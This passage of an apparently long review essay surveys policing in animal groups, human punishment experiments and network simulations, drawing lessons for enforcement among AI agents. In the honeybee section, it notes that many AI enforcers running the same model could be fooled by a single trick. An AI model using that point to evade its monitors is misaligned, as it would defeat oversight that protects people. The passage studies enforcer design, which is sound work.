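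Males unrelated to the two top-ranking families were 55 percent more likely to intervene successfully than males related to them, although the unrelated males had no more power. Unrelated males have fewer relatives to defend, which may help them stop a fight instead of joining it. They may also have reached high rank through something other than family ties, such as size or strength, that makes them better at stopping fights.

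### What came before the collapse of rhesus groups

Captive rhesus groups sometimes collapse into mass fighting in which low-ranking families overthrow the top one. *Shared Accountability Shaping the Destinies of Individual and Groups of Nonhuman Primates* cites a group in which 72 percent of infants died after an overthrow; half of those deaths were miscarriages.

Two papers describe what happened before five collapses at the California National Primate Research Center. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* describes the first two cases below, and *Detection of social group instability among captive rhesus macaques* (Beisner, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes the other three.

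| Group | Loss before the collapse | Time until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Alpha female, treated for conjunctivitis | 4 days |
| 12 | Alpha female, treated for pregnancy complications | 10 days |
| 19 | Alpha male, treated for dental problems | 9 days |
| 13 | Alpha female, treated for a cut hand | 1 day |
| 14 | Alpha male, injured and deposed by early 2011 | Several months |

Three of the five followed the removal of a female, so the loss of policing by males cannot explain them all. The earlier paper proposes that the alpha female holds the top family together, and that the others attack once it weakens. In groups 16 and 12, members of the top family were already less closely related to one another than usual for the groups studied. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* (Wooddell, Kaburu and colleagues, 2016) found that aggression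 also rose within a family after the removal of a senior female who was not the alpha.

Kinship also complicates the evidence that intervention reduces wounding. Groups with closer-knit families had both fewer wounds and more successful intervention, and seven groups are too few to separate the effect of kinship from that of intervention.

Neither paper measured whether intervention declined before a collapse. As a warning sign, the 2015 study instead tracked how often one monkey threatened another and the other signalled submission in return. Such pairs accounted for 58 to 76 percent of the statistical link between aggression and signalling in stable groups, but 39 to 52 percent shortly before a collapse. In group 19, this share began to fall weeks before the alpha male left for dental treatment.

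About a month before the alpha male's removal, researchers had also removed a high-ranking young male from group 19 as an experiment. Two other groups lost a similar male in the same experiment and recovered. Beisner and colleagues conclude that losing a top animal may cause a collapse only when the group is already unstable. The five cases do not include removals that caused no trouble, so they are not enough to judge how dangerous such removals are. An earlier analysis at the centre gave only mixed support for a link between overthrows and the absence of the alpha female.

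The closest evidence of policing failing in a troubled group comes from group 10 in the signalling study. This group had recently gone through two overthrows, and its most active policers were neither the highest-ranking nor the most powerful animals. The researchers infer that these policers had little ability to stop fights. But the overthrows came first, so the weak policing could have resulted from the disorder rather than caused it.

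### Impartial intervention among chimpanzees

Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, used the stricter definition, which excludes any intervention that targets one side. Their main study followed 11 chimpanzees at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, for 586 hours in 2007 and 2008. Keepers had just introduced three new females, and Dig, a 15-year-old male, was displacing the alpha male, Ces.

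The two males were the only policers. They intervened impartially in 69 of 438 conflicts, or 16 percent, and ended 60 of them immediately. In 31 cases a male only walked up to the fight, and in 26 he ran between the combatants. The males faced aggression in response only once. Although they were rivals, they intervened together eight times and succeeded each time.

Policing was much more likely in fights involving more than two animals. The males intervened in fights between females, between males and between the sexes roughly in proportion to how often each occurred, which counts against the idea that they were mainly protecting access to mates. Dig was more inclined than Ces to police fights between males, which would be consistent with guarding his new rank, but this difference is based on only four interventions. Two of the new females ranked just below the two males but never policed.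 The researchers suggest that the group had not yet fully accepted them, or that they did not want to protect a group they had just joined.

To see whether chimpanzees police more when the hierarchy is unstable, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues added records from three other zoos.

| Zoo and period | Hierarchy | Conflicts | Policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Unstable | 438 | 69 |
| Basel | Unstable | 66 | 4 |
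| Chester, 2000–2003 | Unstable at first | 4,000 | 7 |
| Chester, 2005–2006 | Stable | 256 | 0 |
| Arnhem, unstable period | Unstable | 376 | 10 |
| Arnhem, other periods | Stable | 365 | 3 |

The Chester comparison is uninformative because, at the earlier rate of 7 in 4,000, we would expect less than half an intervention in 256 conflicts, so finding none is unsurprising. The evidence from Arnhem is better, but a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 in that direction would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Comparing different zoos is risky because the Chester and Arnhem records left out interventions in which an animal only approached, and these made up almost half of the interventions at Gossau. The researchers also judged stability at these three zoos by general impression.

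High-ranking females policed at both Chester and Arnhem, so the role is not limited to males. If chimpanzees police more in unstable periods, the most disorderly groups would have the most policing, and simple comparisons between groups could make policing look harmful.

### Whether an enforcer must be impartial

Among rhesus monkeys, impartial interveners met the least retaliation. Their targets fought back in 3 of 440 cases (0.7 percent), compared with about 8 percent when the intervener backed an unrelated lower-ranking animal. When it backed a lower-ranking relative in a two-animal fight, targets fought back in 253 of 556 cases (46 percent). (The paper's text describes these as fights on behalf of unrelated animals, but the total matches its count for relatives.) But for high-ranking animals that intervened often, backing an unrelated subordinate was no riskier than intervening impartially.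 Power seems to protect an enforcer that takes sides, unless it is defending a relative.

Beisner and McCowan also draw on human policing to argue that it makes sense to restrain both people when they are fighting each other, but to stop the attacker when one attacks the other. Threatening both in the second case would penalize the victim. The same applies to sanctions on AI agents. An enforcer can pause two agents that are in conflict without judging between them, but to fine a free rider fairly, it must act against that agent in particular. It can still be impartial in a broader sense by having no stake in who wins and applying the same rule whichever agent breaks it.

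Primatologists have not agreed on the wider definition. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues class aggression aimed at a wrongdoer as punishment rather than policing. *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* defined policing as impartial four years after Beisner and McCowan's proposal. A direct test would compare how often impartial and side-taking interventions stop similar fights when the interveners have similar power. The rhesus and chimpanzee studies do not make that comparison.

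## Elephants, baboons and honeybees: cases that limit the macaque result

The pigtailed macaques fought more fiercely when Flack shut three dominant males indoors, but that result may not apply to every group of animals. Young elephants in South Africa became dangerous when they grew up without older bulls, which seems to fit the macaque result. But a baboon troop in Kenya became calmer after its most aggressive males died, and honeybees suppress cheating without any powerful enforcers.

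### Elephants that grew up without older bulls

From 1981, managers stocked Pilanesberg National Park, a fenced reserve in South Africa, with young elephants orphaned by culls in Kruger National Park. Trucks at the time could carry only elephants up to about ten years old, so the males grew up without older males. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001) reports that elephants at Pilanesberg killed up to 50 white rhinos between 1992 and 1997.

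The killers were young males in musth, a periodic state of high testosterone and aggression linked to competition for mates. Males normally enter musth from about the age of 28, but these males began at 18. Musth normally lengthens gradually over the years, but Slotow and van Dyk (2001) found in *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality* that these males stayed in it for a full term the first time.

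In February and March 1998, managers brought in six bulls aged 25 to 35 from Kruger. At the time, the park had 93 elephants, including 17 independent males aged 18 to 25. The killings stopped and the young males' musth periods became shorter. Rob Slotow and his colleagues published the result in Nature in November 2000.

They proposed that older bulls suppress musth in younger ones through dominance. In *Delinquent Elephants*, a Living on Earth radio interview, Slotow said that the young males' musth began to shorten after about eight months, when the first of the Kruger bulls came into musth. He also suggested that the young males had never learned to back down, because they had never met a bull that could beat them. Rhinos that turned and left a confrontation would normally have been safe, but these elephants chased and gored them.

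Each older bull stayed mostly in one part of the 500-square-kilometre reserve rather than patrolling all of it. Slotow and van Dyk (2004), in *Ranging of older male elephants introduced to an existing small population*, tracked the bulls by radio collar and found that each spent about half its time in a core area of 3 to 23 square kilometres and nearly all of it within a wider range of 24 to 139 square kilometres. During musth they moved to where the females were, which would have brought them into contact with young males competing for the same mates. Ludman (1999), in *A lesson in taking no bull*, reports that each of the six had met every other elephant in the park within a year. Young males had also begun to appear with wounds, and Slotow thought the older bulls might have inflicted them as discipline.

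None of these accounts describes an older bull intervening to protect a rhino. A bull that threatens a younger rival is competing for himself, and the rhinos may benefit only as a side effect. The elephants are therefore evidence that a few powerful animals can restrain others, but it is unclear whether they do so by policing.

### What the reintroduction can and cannot prove

The end of the killings is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they had come in bursts. Researchers confirmed killings in 1994 and 1996 and inferred an earlier set in 1992 from incomplete records. One year without killings after the bulls arrived would have meant little. But by the time the Nature paper appeared, there had been no killings for almost three years, longer than the usual gap of about two.

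Managers had also been killing the male elephants they found nearest to dead rhinos. This stopped the rhino deaths each time, but only until another young male matured and came into musth, so killing these males could explain a pause in the deaths more easily than a lasting end to them.

Elephants at a second reserve, Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park, were also orphans from Kruger, and they killed 63 rhinos between 1991 and October 2001. In the last seven months of 1999 they killed 21, while Pilanesberg, which already had its older bulls, reported none. Managers brought ten older bulls to Hluhluwe-Umfolozi in May 2000. Killings fell that year, and elephants killed no rhinos from September 2000 to May 2001 and only two in the next five months. The season does not explain the lull, which included September to December, because 83 percent of the killings had taken place between July and December.

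Killings declined in both parks after older bulls arrived, and the bulls arrived at different times, which makes coincidence less likely but still possible. Managers at Hluhluwe-Umfolozi acted soon after an unusually bad year, so some decline was likely anyway. Slotow and his colleagues estimated that at least four elephants were responsible for the killings there, so a change in a few animals could have produced most of the drop.

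Orphaning may have contributed to the violence. *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants*, which used playback experiments at Pilanesberg between 2007 and 2010, links such disruption to poorer judgment of threats. But the killings began about a decade after the first orphans arrived and stopped while the young males were still orphans, so orphaning alone may not explain when they killed.

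*Wise old elephants keep the young calm*, from the University of Exeter, describes a three-year study of 281 male elephants in Botswana that also found more aggression when fewer older males were present. The researchers suggest that older bulls may make the young feel less threatened, or may police their aggression towards other species. The study was only observational, but it covered far more animals than either reintroduction.

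Slotow and colleagues recommend two or four older males for other parks with fewer than 75 elephants, and six for parks with larger populations. They advise against adding more than necessary because big bulls destroy large trees.

### A baboon troop that lost its most aggressive males

In the early 1980s, some males of Forest Troop, a group of wild olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara Reserve, began raiding the rubbish pit of a tourist lodge. Only the more aggressive males went, because they had to compete there with males from another troop. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat in the pit killed all the raiders, who made up 46 percent of the troop's adult males, but no other member of the troop.

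*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) reports that before the outbreak, the raiders were involved in 15.1 aggressive encounters with other males per 100 hours of observation, compared with 4.0 for the males that stayed away. The raiders also ranked somewhat higher on average (6.5 compared with 9.5), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The disease therefore removed the troop's most aggressive males, but not necessarily its most dominant.

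By 1986 the troop was noticeably calmer. Sapolsky and Share then did not observe it closely again until 1993, by which time newcomers had replaced every male from the outbreak years. The researchers compared the new males with those of a troop about 50 kilometres away and with Forest Troop before the outbreak.

| Measure | Forest Troop, 1993–1996 | Comparison troops |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression towards females, per 100 hours | 1.1 | 6.1 |
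| Serious aggression between males, per 100 hours | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Fights between males of adjacent rank, relative to an even spread | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The males still fought each other about as often as males in the comparison troops did (the difference between 6.8 and 8.3 was not statistically significant). But they attacked females far less, and they mostly fought males close to their own rank instead of harassing those far below them. Low-ranking males also lacked the raised stress hormones that Sapolsky and Share had measured in such males before the outbreak.

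### Why losing powerful animals can have opposite effects

When an animal disappears, its group is spared the attacks it would have made but also loses its help in stopping other fights. Removing the three macaque males took away most of their group's effective policing. Losing the raiding baboons removed a major source of aggression, and Sapolsky and Share do not describe them as stopping other animals' fights.

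The two studies also measured different things. Sapolsky and Share compared seven raiders with eight other males before the outbreak. All fifteen averaged 9.2 aggressive encounters per 100 hours. Deleting the raiders from the records lowers the average to 4.0, even if no survivor changes its behaviour. Flack compared the remaining macaques' behaviour with how the same animals behaved on normal days, so her results show how they responded to the loss.

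The loss of the raiders cannot explain the calm of the 1990s, because all the males were new by then. Young male baboons leave the troop they were born in and join another, so the newcomers must either have adopted Forest Troop's habits after they arrived or have behaved differently from the start. Sapolsky and Share watched five newcomers and found that they initially displaced and attacked females about as often as newcomers elsewhere, which counts against the idea that the troop attracted unusually gentle males.

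Sapolsky and Share also found no evidence that the troop taught newcomers through punishment or reward. Resident males were no more likely to attack a newcomer just after he had been aggressive than at other times, and females did not become less friendly after he misbehaved. Females groomed newcomers sooner than females in the other troop did, whatever the newcomers had just done. Sapolsky and Share think the newcomers either copied the resident males or became calmer because the females were friendlier. The study had only five newcomers, so it could have missed some punishment, but the troop seems to have stayed calm without relying on it.

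Alternatively, the males may have had less reason to compete, because the troop now had 2.6 females for each male instead of about one. Sapolsky and Share checked five earlier studies of baboon troops with at least two females per male, and found that those troops behaved more like ordinary troops than like Forest Troop. But each study covered only some of the relevant behaviour. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published with the study, cautions that a single study without experiments can't easily settle how the calm passed to new males.

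Sapolsky and Share suggest that many males arriving at once, or one male exploiting the others' restraint, might destroy the calm. A group that lives peacefully without enforcers may therefore still be unable to deal with a determined cheat.

### Honeybees: policing by thousands of workers

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers eat these eggs but mostly spare the queen's. Workers do not need high rank or unusual strength to do this, because eggs cannot resist.

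Genetics helps explain why workers would stop each other from reproducing. A worker can expect a quarter of her genes to be present in the queen's son, who is her brother. For another worker's son, the expected share depends on how many males the queen has mated with:

share of genes in another worker's son = 1/8 + 1/(4 × number of fathers)

The formula assumes that each male fathers an equal share of the workers. With one father the result is 3/8, so a worker passes on more of her genes through her sisters' sons than through the queen's sons. With two fathers she passes on the same amount through either, and with ten the result is only 0.15, which favours eating other workers' eggs. But a worker's own son carries half her genes, so she has a reason both to police the others and to lay eggs herself, much as a player in a public goods game gains from free riding while others contribute.

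Workers may also police each other because egg-laying by workers makes a colony less productive. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers had neglected this effect, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of that research, concludes that workers police to keep the colony efficient and not purely because of relatedness. However, lecture notes from the University of Sussex describe data from nearly 90 species of ants, bees and wasps that support a role for relatedness. Workers produced very few of the males in species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and a larger share in other species. Both explanations can hold, since a worker can benefit from both effects.

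Policing also seems to discourage workers from reproducing. Wenseleers and Ratnieks, in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten wasp species and the honeybee, and found that a smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species that were better at killing worker-laid eggs. If nestmates eat 98 of every 100 eggs a worker lays, she gains little from laying them and does better to help raise the queen's young. This deterrence could evolve over generations without individual bees learning from punishment. The comparison covers only 11 species, though, and other differences between them could contribute to the pattern.

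### Why a colony can lose any of its enforcers

Suppose 1,000 workers each have a 0.5 percent chance of finding and eating a particular egg, independently of one another. The chance that all of them miss it is

0.995^1000 = 0.0067, or 0.67 percent

The chance rises to only 0.68 percent if three workers die, and to about 8 percent if half the workers die. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why losing any few workers would barely affect a colony, whereas the macaque group had no one to replace its three males.

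This protection depends on the workers failing independently. They recognize eggs partly by chemical signals, and a worker that imitates the queen's signals can deceive all of them at once. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare "anarchistic" honeybees whose eggs carry high levels of queen-like chemicals, which presumably help the eggs escape policing. Cape honeybees invade colonies of another subspecies, where the workers treat them as queens. A thousand AI enforcers running the same model could share a similar weakness, because a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

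An insect that eats eggs is not necessarily policing. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers begin to eat worker-laid eggs only once the colony is large, according to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*. Relatedness stays the same as the colony grows, so it cannot explain the change. Workers in this species are very unlikely to lay eggs while a fertile queen is present, according to *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, and even without a queen they took about 60 days to start laying. The ants may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar, in which case the behaviour may have little to do with preventing cheating.

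### When a group depends on a few powerful members

These cases suggest that a few powerful individuals are most likely to keep the peace where stopping a conflict takes strength that few members have, and where those members use it to stop fights rather than start them. The baboons show that aggressive males can be the main source of trouble, and the honeybees show that a group can do without powerful enforcers when any member can undo a violation at little risk.

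The elephant evidence supports the idea that powerful individuals matter, but it complicates the explanation of the macaque result. If older bulls can restrain younger ones just by competing with them, the dominant macaques may have restrained others in the same way.

Whether AI agents should have a few enforcers or many depends partly on how developers design the system. If any agent can safely block a forbidden transfer, there is less need to give a few agents special power. But if blocking it requires access that would be dangerous if misused, giving many agents that access could create more potential cheats than it stops.

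## Human groups with one appointed punisher

Flack could not choose which macaques had power, but experimenters can give one person the sole power to punish and compare that group with one in which everyone can punish. O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt did this in 2009 with a public goods game. Groups with a single punisher contributed about as much as groups in which everyone could punish, and they earned more after subtracting the costs of punishment.

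A single punisher can save the group money by avoiding duplicate fines. In many experiments on peer punishment, a player pays 1 point to take 3 points from another player, and both amounts disappear. If three contributors each pay 2 points to fine the same free rider, the group loses 24 points, compared with 8 if only one of them does.

### Fining only the lowest contributor

In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) removed the punisher's discretion by using a computer program, the "hired gun", that fined only the lowest contributor. They took the idea partly from traffic police, who tend to ticket the fastest car instead of every speeding car.

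Players were in groups of four and had 5 tokens each. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it, while a contributed token paid $2 to every member, or $8 in all. Including a fixed payment of $1, each player earned $16 if nobody contributed and $41 if everybody contributed everything. The program set its fine by a formula:

fine = $3 × (second-lowest contribution − lowest contribution) + $3

Suppose the contributions are 1, 3, 5 and 5 tokens. Before the fine, the lowest contributor earns $6 more than the next lowest. After the $9 fine, they earn $3 less. If all four contribute the same amount but less than 5, each pays $3. If they all contribute everything, nobody pays, and this is the only outcome in which no player can gain by changing their own contribution.

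Players met new, randomly chosen partners every round. The table shows averages per player over ten rounds.

| Game | Tokens contributed | Punishment costs | Earnings after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First ten rounds* | | | |
| No punishment | 1.56 | none | $23.82 |
| *After ten rounds without punishment* | | | |
| Compulsory hired gun | 4.57 | $1.06 | $37.28 |
| Optional hired gun | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
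| Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
| *After ten rounds of peer punishment* | | | |
| Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |
| Peer punishment and optional hired gun | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |

In the optional version, a group had to raise $2 before each round to hire the program. Any player could leave the payment to the others, which is second-order free riding, but groups without peer punishment hired the program 85 percent of the time and usually paid more than the $2 required. Andreoni and Gee suggest that players were willing to pay because the fee was small compared with the gain. The fee averaged 50 cents per player, and in theory hiring the program raised each player's earnings by $25.

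The optional hired-gun program and peer punishment produced almost the same contributions, so the difference in earnings came mainly from punishing less. Fines cost players more through the program, an average of 74 cents for each dollar taken, compared with 33 cents under peer punishment. Given both options, players hired the program 72 percent of the time and spent much less on punishing one another.

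The size of the advantage is less certain. Each comparison used only three or four sessions of 12 people, and in the first set of games the gap between the optional hired gun and peer punishment narrowed over the last five rounds. Average earnings under peer punishment were also $7.80 higher for players who had started without punishment than for those who had used it from the start. Andreoni and Gee call this difference surprising and do not explain it, though it is larger than the $4.75 by which the optional hired gun beat peer punishment in the first set.

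### How the rule rescues the five-player group

The same rule can start cooperation in the five-player group from the first section, where one enforcer with a 6-point fine could only maintain full cooperation once it existed. Suppose the enforcer still imposes one 6-point fine, but always on the lowest contributor, breaking ties at random.

If all four members contribute nothing, each expects to lose 1.5 points to the fine. A member who contributes one point gets half of it back, losing 0.5, but escapes the fine because the other three have contributed less, and so ends up 1 point better off. The other three now expect to lose 2 points each in fines, which gives them more reason to contribute.

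The same calculation applies whenever the four contribute equally, whether they each give 3 points or 9, so contributions rise until everyone gives all 10. They then stay at 10, as they did under the original rule.

A random fine fails because the enforcer chooses among all members who contribute less than the full 10 points, so a member who contributes one point is as likely to be fined as one who contributes nothing. Members can avoid the risk only by contributing all 10 points, at a loss of 5. If four members are equally likely to be fined, the fine would have to exceed 20 points to make that worthwhile. Under the lowest-contributor rule, any fine above 5 points is enough to start and maintain cooperation.

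This could take ten rounds if members add only one point at a time. But Andreoni and Gee's players raised their contributions sharply as soon as the program was introduced. They had read instructions explaining the rule and passed a quiz, so groups that must learn the rule from experience might take longer.

Kleiman's announced order of priority also concentrates the threat, but the enforcer must name a first target in advance. The lowest-contributor rule picks the target by behaviour, which seems fairer and gives every member a reason to contribute more, but the enforcer must be able to tell who contributed least. If it can only guess among the four members, each member's expected fine is again 1.5 points whatever they do, and nobody has a reason to contribute.

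### Elected and randomly chosen monitors in Uganda

People may respond differently to a human punisher they have chosen, whereas a program applies its rule the same way however it is selected. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested the effect of choosing the punisher in a study of 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, published in 2011. The farmers played a public goods game in which one person, the monitor, could punish the others. In some groups a lottery picked the monitor, and in others the farmers elected one by secret ballot.

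F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) reports that monitors picked by lottery produced a lasting rise in contributions, and that elected monitors produced a further lasting rise. Washington Monthly's *How Politics Can Make People Cooperate* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that elections helped even though the monitors had no motive to seek re-election and there was little information about the candidates.

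One explanation is that people obey an authority more readily when they consider it legitimate. But elections also changed who held power. According to F1000, the winners were disproportionately male, locally born, better educated and richer. Farmers may have contributed more because they respected or feared these people, whatever they thought of the election. A cleaner test would put the same monitor in charge of two similar groups and tell only one group that its members had elected the monitor.

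*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) also examined how the farmers behaved in their own cooperatives, where they faced a similar temptation to free ride. Farmers who deferred more to the monitor in the game cooperated more there, as did those who saw their cooperative's leaders as more legitimate. These correlations make it less likely that the game measured something peculiar to the experiment, but they don't show that legitimacy caused the cooperation. Farmers who like their cooperative may both contribute more and think better of its leaders.

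### Players who hand over their power to punish

In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let groups create their own enforcer gradually. The 350 students played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each student began a round with 20 units of money and could contribute any amount to a pool that returned 0.3 units to every member for each unit contributed. A player could then pay 1 unit to take money from another, and the amount taken equalled the punisher's power.

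Everyone started with a power of 1, which was too little for one person to deter free riding. A player who withheld all 20 units gained 14, but a punisher with a power of 1 could take at most 10 from that player in a round. If two others transferred all their power to the punisher, the punisher had a power of 3 and could take 15 units by paying 5. Players could transfer power in steps of 0.1 and could change their transfers each round.

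Gross and colleagues compared three versions of the game. In the first, power stayed fixed at 1. In the second, players transferred power as they wished. In the third, each group copied the transfers of a voluntary group, so its members had the same power as their counterparts in every round but could not choose who held it.

Contributions started at about half the endowment in all three versions. They then fell by about 0.28 units a round with fixed power and rose by about 0.18 with voluntary transfers. The paper reports that contributions also declined with copied transfers, but its estimates imply a fall of only 0.06 a round, or about one unit over the whole experiment, compared with five under fixed power. Copied transfers may have helped a little, although the difference from fixed power was not statistically significant. Earnings grew significantly faster with voluntary transfers than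 with copied ones.

The players who gave power away were mostly second-order free riders, meaning they had punished little. They tended to give it to members who contributed and had already paid to punish free riders. In effect, they compensated the punishers with power instead of money, and the others did not penalize them for it. Contributions also rose when power became more concentrated, before anyone used it, so players were responding to the threat of fines as well as to actual fines.

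Powerful members usually earned less than the rest of their group because they kept paying to punish. They received no salary for this role. That arrangement was enough for a 90-minute experiment, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent police force.

Voluntary transfer still failed in 10 of the 27 groups, where contributions fell over time. Although these groups started out about as cooperative as the successful ones and gave away about as much power for the first two thirds of the experiment, they were less likely to give the most power to the member who had most reliably punished free riders, and they sometimes passed it around in circles. Gross and colleagues conclude that choosing the right person was crucial. But they sorted the groups by outcome afterwards, so failing cooperation could also have led members to withdraw their support from a good punisher.

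The copied groups did not choose their enforcer, and nothing ensured that the powerful member was willing to punish. So the experiment, like the Ugandan elections, does not separate the effect of choosing an enforcer from the effect of getting a better one.

People can settle on a punisher without a formal way to choose one. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, gave some group members a greater ability to punish than others. Groups tacitly left the punishing to the strongest member, even when that member lost money by doing it. This resembles the macaques, whose most powerful males did most of the policing, though the experimenters gave the students their strength.

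A group that can choose its own rules may also avoid the enforcement it needs. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) used a public goods game to sort people into cooperative and uncooperative groups. Under imposed rules with monitoring and high penalties, both kinds of group generally contributed a lot. When groups voted on their own rules, the uncooperative ones did not reach high cooperation. The system included rewards as well as penalties and had no single human punisher, so the result does not contradict the Ugandan one. But it suggests that elections work best where most members already want cooperation, which was probably true of the Ugandan farmers, who had joined a cooperative.

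### Punishers who free ride or profit from punishing

The only punisher in a group faces no threat of punishment. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* describes mixed results from experiments that gave leaders sole power to punish, and points to the temptation to abuse that power. The enforcer in the five-player example has the same temptation, because it earns more by withholding. Gross and colleagues' groups had some protection against abuse, because any member who had kept some power could punish the most powerful member, and supporters could take their power back in the next round. The hired gun had no money of its own to withhold, but Andreoni and Gee warn that a human in the same role might abuse it. They cite the economist Ken Binmore's advice to keep such an authority relatively weak.

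Paying punishers for each punishment creates a different problem, because it gives them an incentive to punish people who contribute. Suppose the enforcer in the five-player group keeps every 6-point fine. When everyone contributes, it earns 25 points if it fines nobody and 31 if it fines one contributor. The members can then expect fines even when they all contribute, so they have less reason to contribute. The five-player group is stable only if the enforcer has no such incentive or a rule prevents it from fining contributors.

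Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found in experiments that paying third parties to punish made the people they punished contribute less to others. People normally take punishment as a sign that others disapprove of selfishness, but they may not if they know the punisher is making money. The groups did not recognize this problem and offered payments for severe punishment, which further reduced cooperation and left them worse off.

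An experiment with real leaders in Liberia produced a similar result. According to the review *Punishment*, punishment by these leaders promoted cooperation only when they received a flat fee for the role, not when they benefited from each punishment. A flat fee doesn't guarantee that an enforcer is honest, but it removes the financial incentive to punish more people. *Punishment* also argues that central punishment works better when people see the authority as impartial. An enforcer who profits from each punishment will find it hard to appear impartial.

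### When the punisher cannot see clearly

In most of these experiments, the punisher could see exactly what each player contributed. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise*, gave one player all the power to punish in a 30-round game with imperfect information about contributions. This eliminated "perverse" punishment of players who contribute, but it did not increase cooperation. Putting one person in charge can stop members from punishing each other out of spite without making free riders easier to identify.

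People may still prefer a central punisher under some conditions. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015), players could move between groups with different systems of punishment, and the researchers varied how well players could observe one another's contributions. Their theory predicted that players would choose a central authority unless contributions were too hard to observe. In the experiment, the central authority's success depended on how visible contributions were, combined with how well it avoided punishing contributors. A single enforcer is therefore most useful where members punish one another unfairly and the enforcer can see who is cheating.

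## Simulated populations: how many enforcers are needed

Most of the laboratory groups had four or five members and one punisher, so they give little idea of how many enforcers a population of hundreds would need. Researchers can vary that number freely in a simulation, and their answers range from a few percent of the population to almost half, partly because the simulated agents do very different jobs.

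### Bots scattered through a network

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, PNAS, March 2026) presents a model in which ordinary players on a network either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Cooperating takes c from the player and gives the neighbour a larger amount, b. Players occasionally copy a neighbour, with a slight preference for those who earn more. Bots occupy random positions and always follow the same rule. In the basic model, nobody copies them.

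The paper compares tit-for-tat bots with neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone. Tit-for-tat bots cooperate with cooperators, so a cooperator earns b − c from them and a defector earns nothing.

Without bots, cooperators can protect themselves by forming clusters, but this works only if b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours each player has. When it is smaller, bots can make up the difference. For cooperators to average more than half of the ordinary players in the long run, the network needs at least this many:

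minimum share of tit-for-tat bots = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

Dividing the result by c/b gives the larger minimum for neutral bots. The main simulations used 800 positions with four neighbours each, and payoffs equivalent to c = 2 and b = 7. The minimum is then 5 percent for tit-for-tat bots, or about 38 bots, and 17 percent for neutral bots. With ten neighbours, the minimum for tit-for-tat bots rises to 21 percent.

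Reaching the minimum only brings cooperation to one half. The best share was between 40 and 50 percent, which is far from a few enforcers. The paper's approximate formula implies these levels of cooperation:

| Bots in the network | Cooperators among ordinary players |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Neutral, at their best share (about 48%) | 56% |
| Tit-for-tat, at their best share (about 41%) | 78% |

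Cooperation stays well below 100 percent partly because the model assumes that earnings have only a weak influence on whom players copy.

Beyond the best share, adding bots hurts cooperation because they replace the neighbours that players learn from. If a player has m ordinary neighbours, the influence of earnings on its choice is proportional to 1 − 1/m. This is 0.75 with four ordinary neighbours and zero with one, because the player can then copy only that neighbour, however little it earns. As bots fill the network, more players are left with one ordinary neighbour and cooperation stops spreading. This limit might not apply to an AI enforcer that watched from outside the network, because it would not replace any neighbours.

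Neutral bots do nothing and tit-for-tat bots respond only to how a neighbour treats them, so neither kind polices dealings between others. But the general version of the formula depends only on the difference between what bots give cooperators and what they give defectors, so it also covers a bot that polices by fining defecting neighbours and leaving cooperators alone. If the fine equals b − c, the minimum share of bots is again 5 percent. If the fine is five times as large, the minimum falls to 1.2 percent, or about ten bots among 800 positions.

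### Bots that penalize everyone nearby

*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies third-party bots that cannot tell cooperators from defectors. Each bot changes the earnings of all its neighbours by the same amount. When everyone interacts with everyone, the bots don't affect the outcome, because cooperators' and defectors' earnings change equally and defectors keep their advantage.

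On a grid of 10,000 positions, the same indiscriminate penalty helped cooperators. Most isolated cooperators disappeared early, leaving a few clusters of cooperators, so most bots ended up next to defectors. Their penalties made those defectors less attractive to copy. In a mild version of the dilemma, bots with the strongest penalty needed to fill only 10 percent of the positions to maintain high cooperation. Bots that gave out benefits were less effective, since most of the benefits also went to defectors.

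In a harsher version, only fairly small penalties sustained high cooperation. Adding penalizing bots reduced average earnings, even where cooperation persisted. These bots are at best a crude form of policing, and they work only when the agents nearby happen to be cheats.

### One idle drone and two supervisors

In *Enforcement Agents* (Tamang and Bora, 2025), the enforcers do act against a particular offender. Six simulated drones guard a small circle at the centre of a map, and a new enemy appears every 15 steps. One drone, picked at random, ignores enemies. If an enforcer comes close enough to notice that a drone isn't responding to a nearby enemy, it switches that drone back to normal behaviour. A run succeeds if the drones protect the centre for 1,200 steps.

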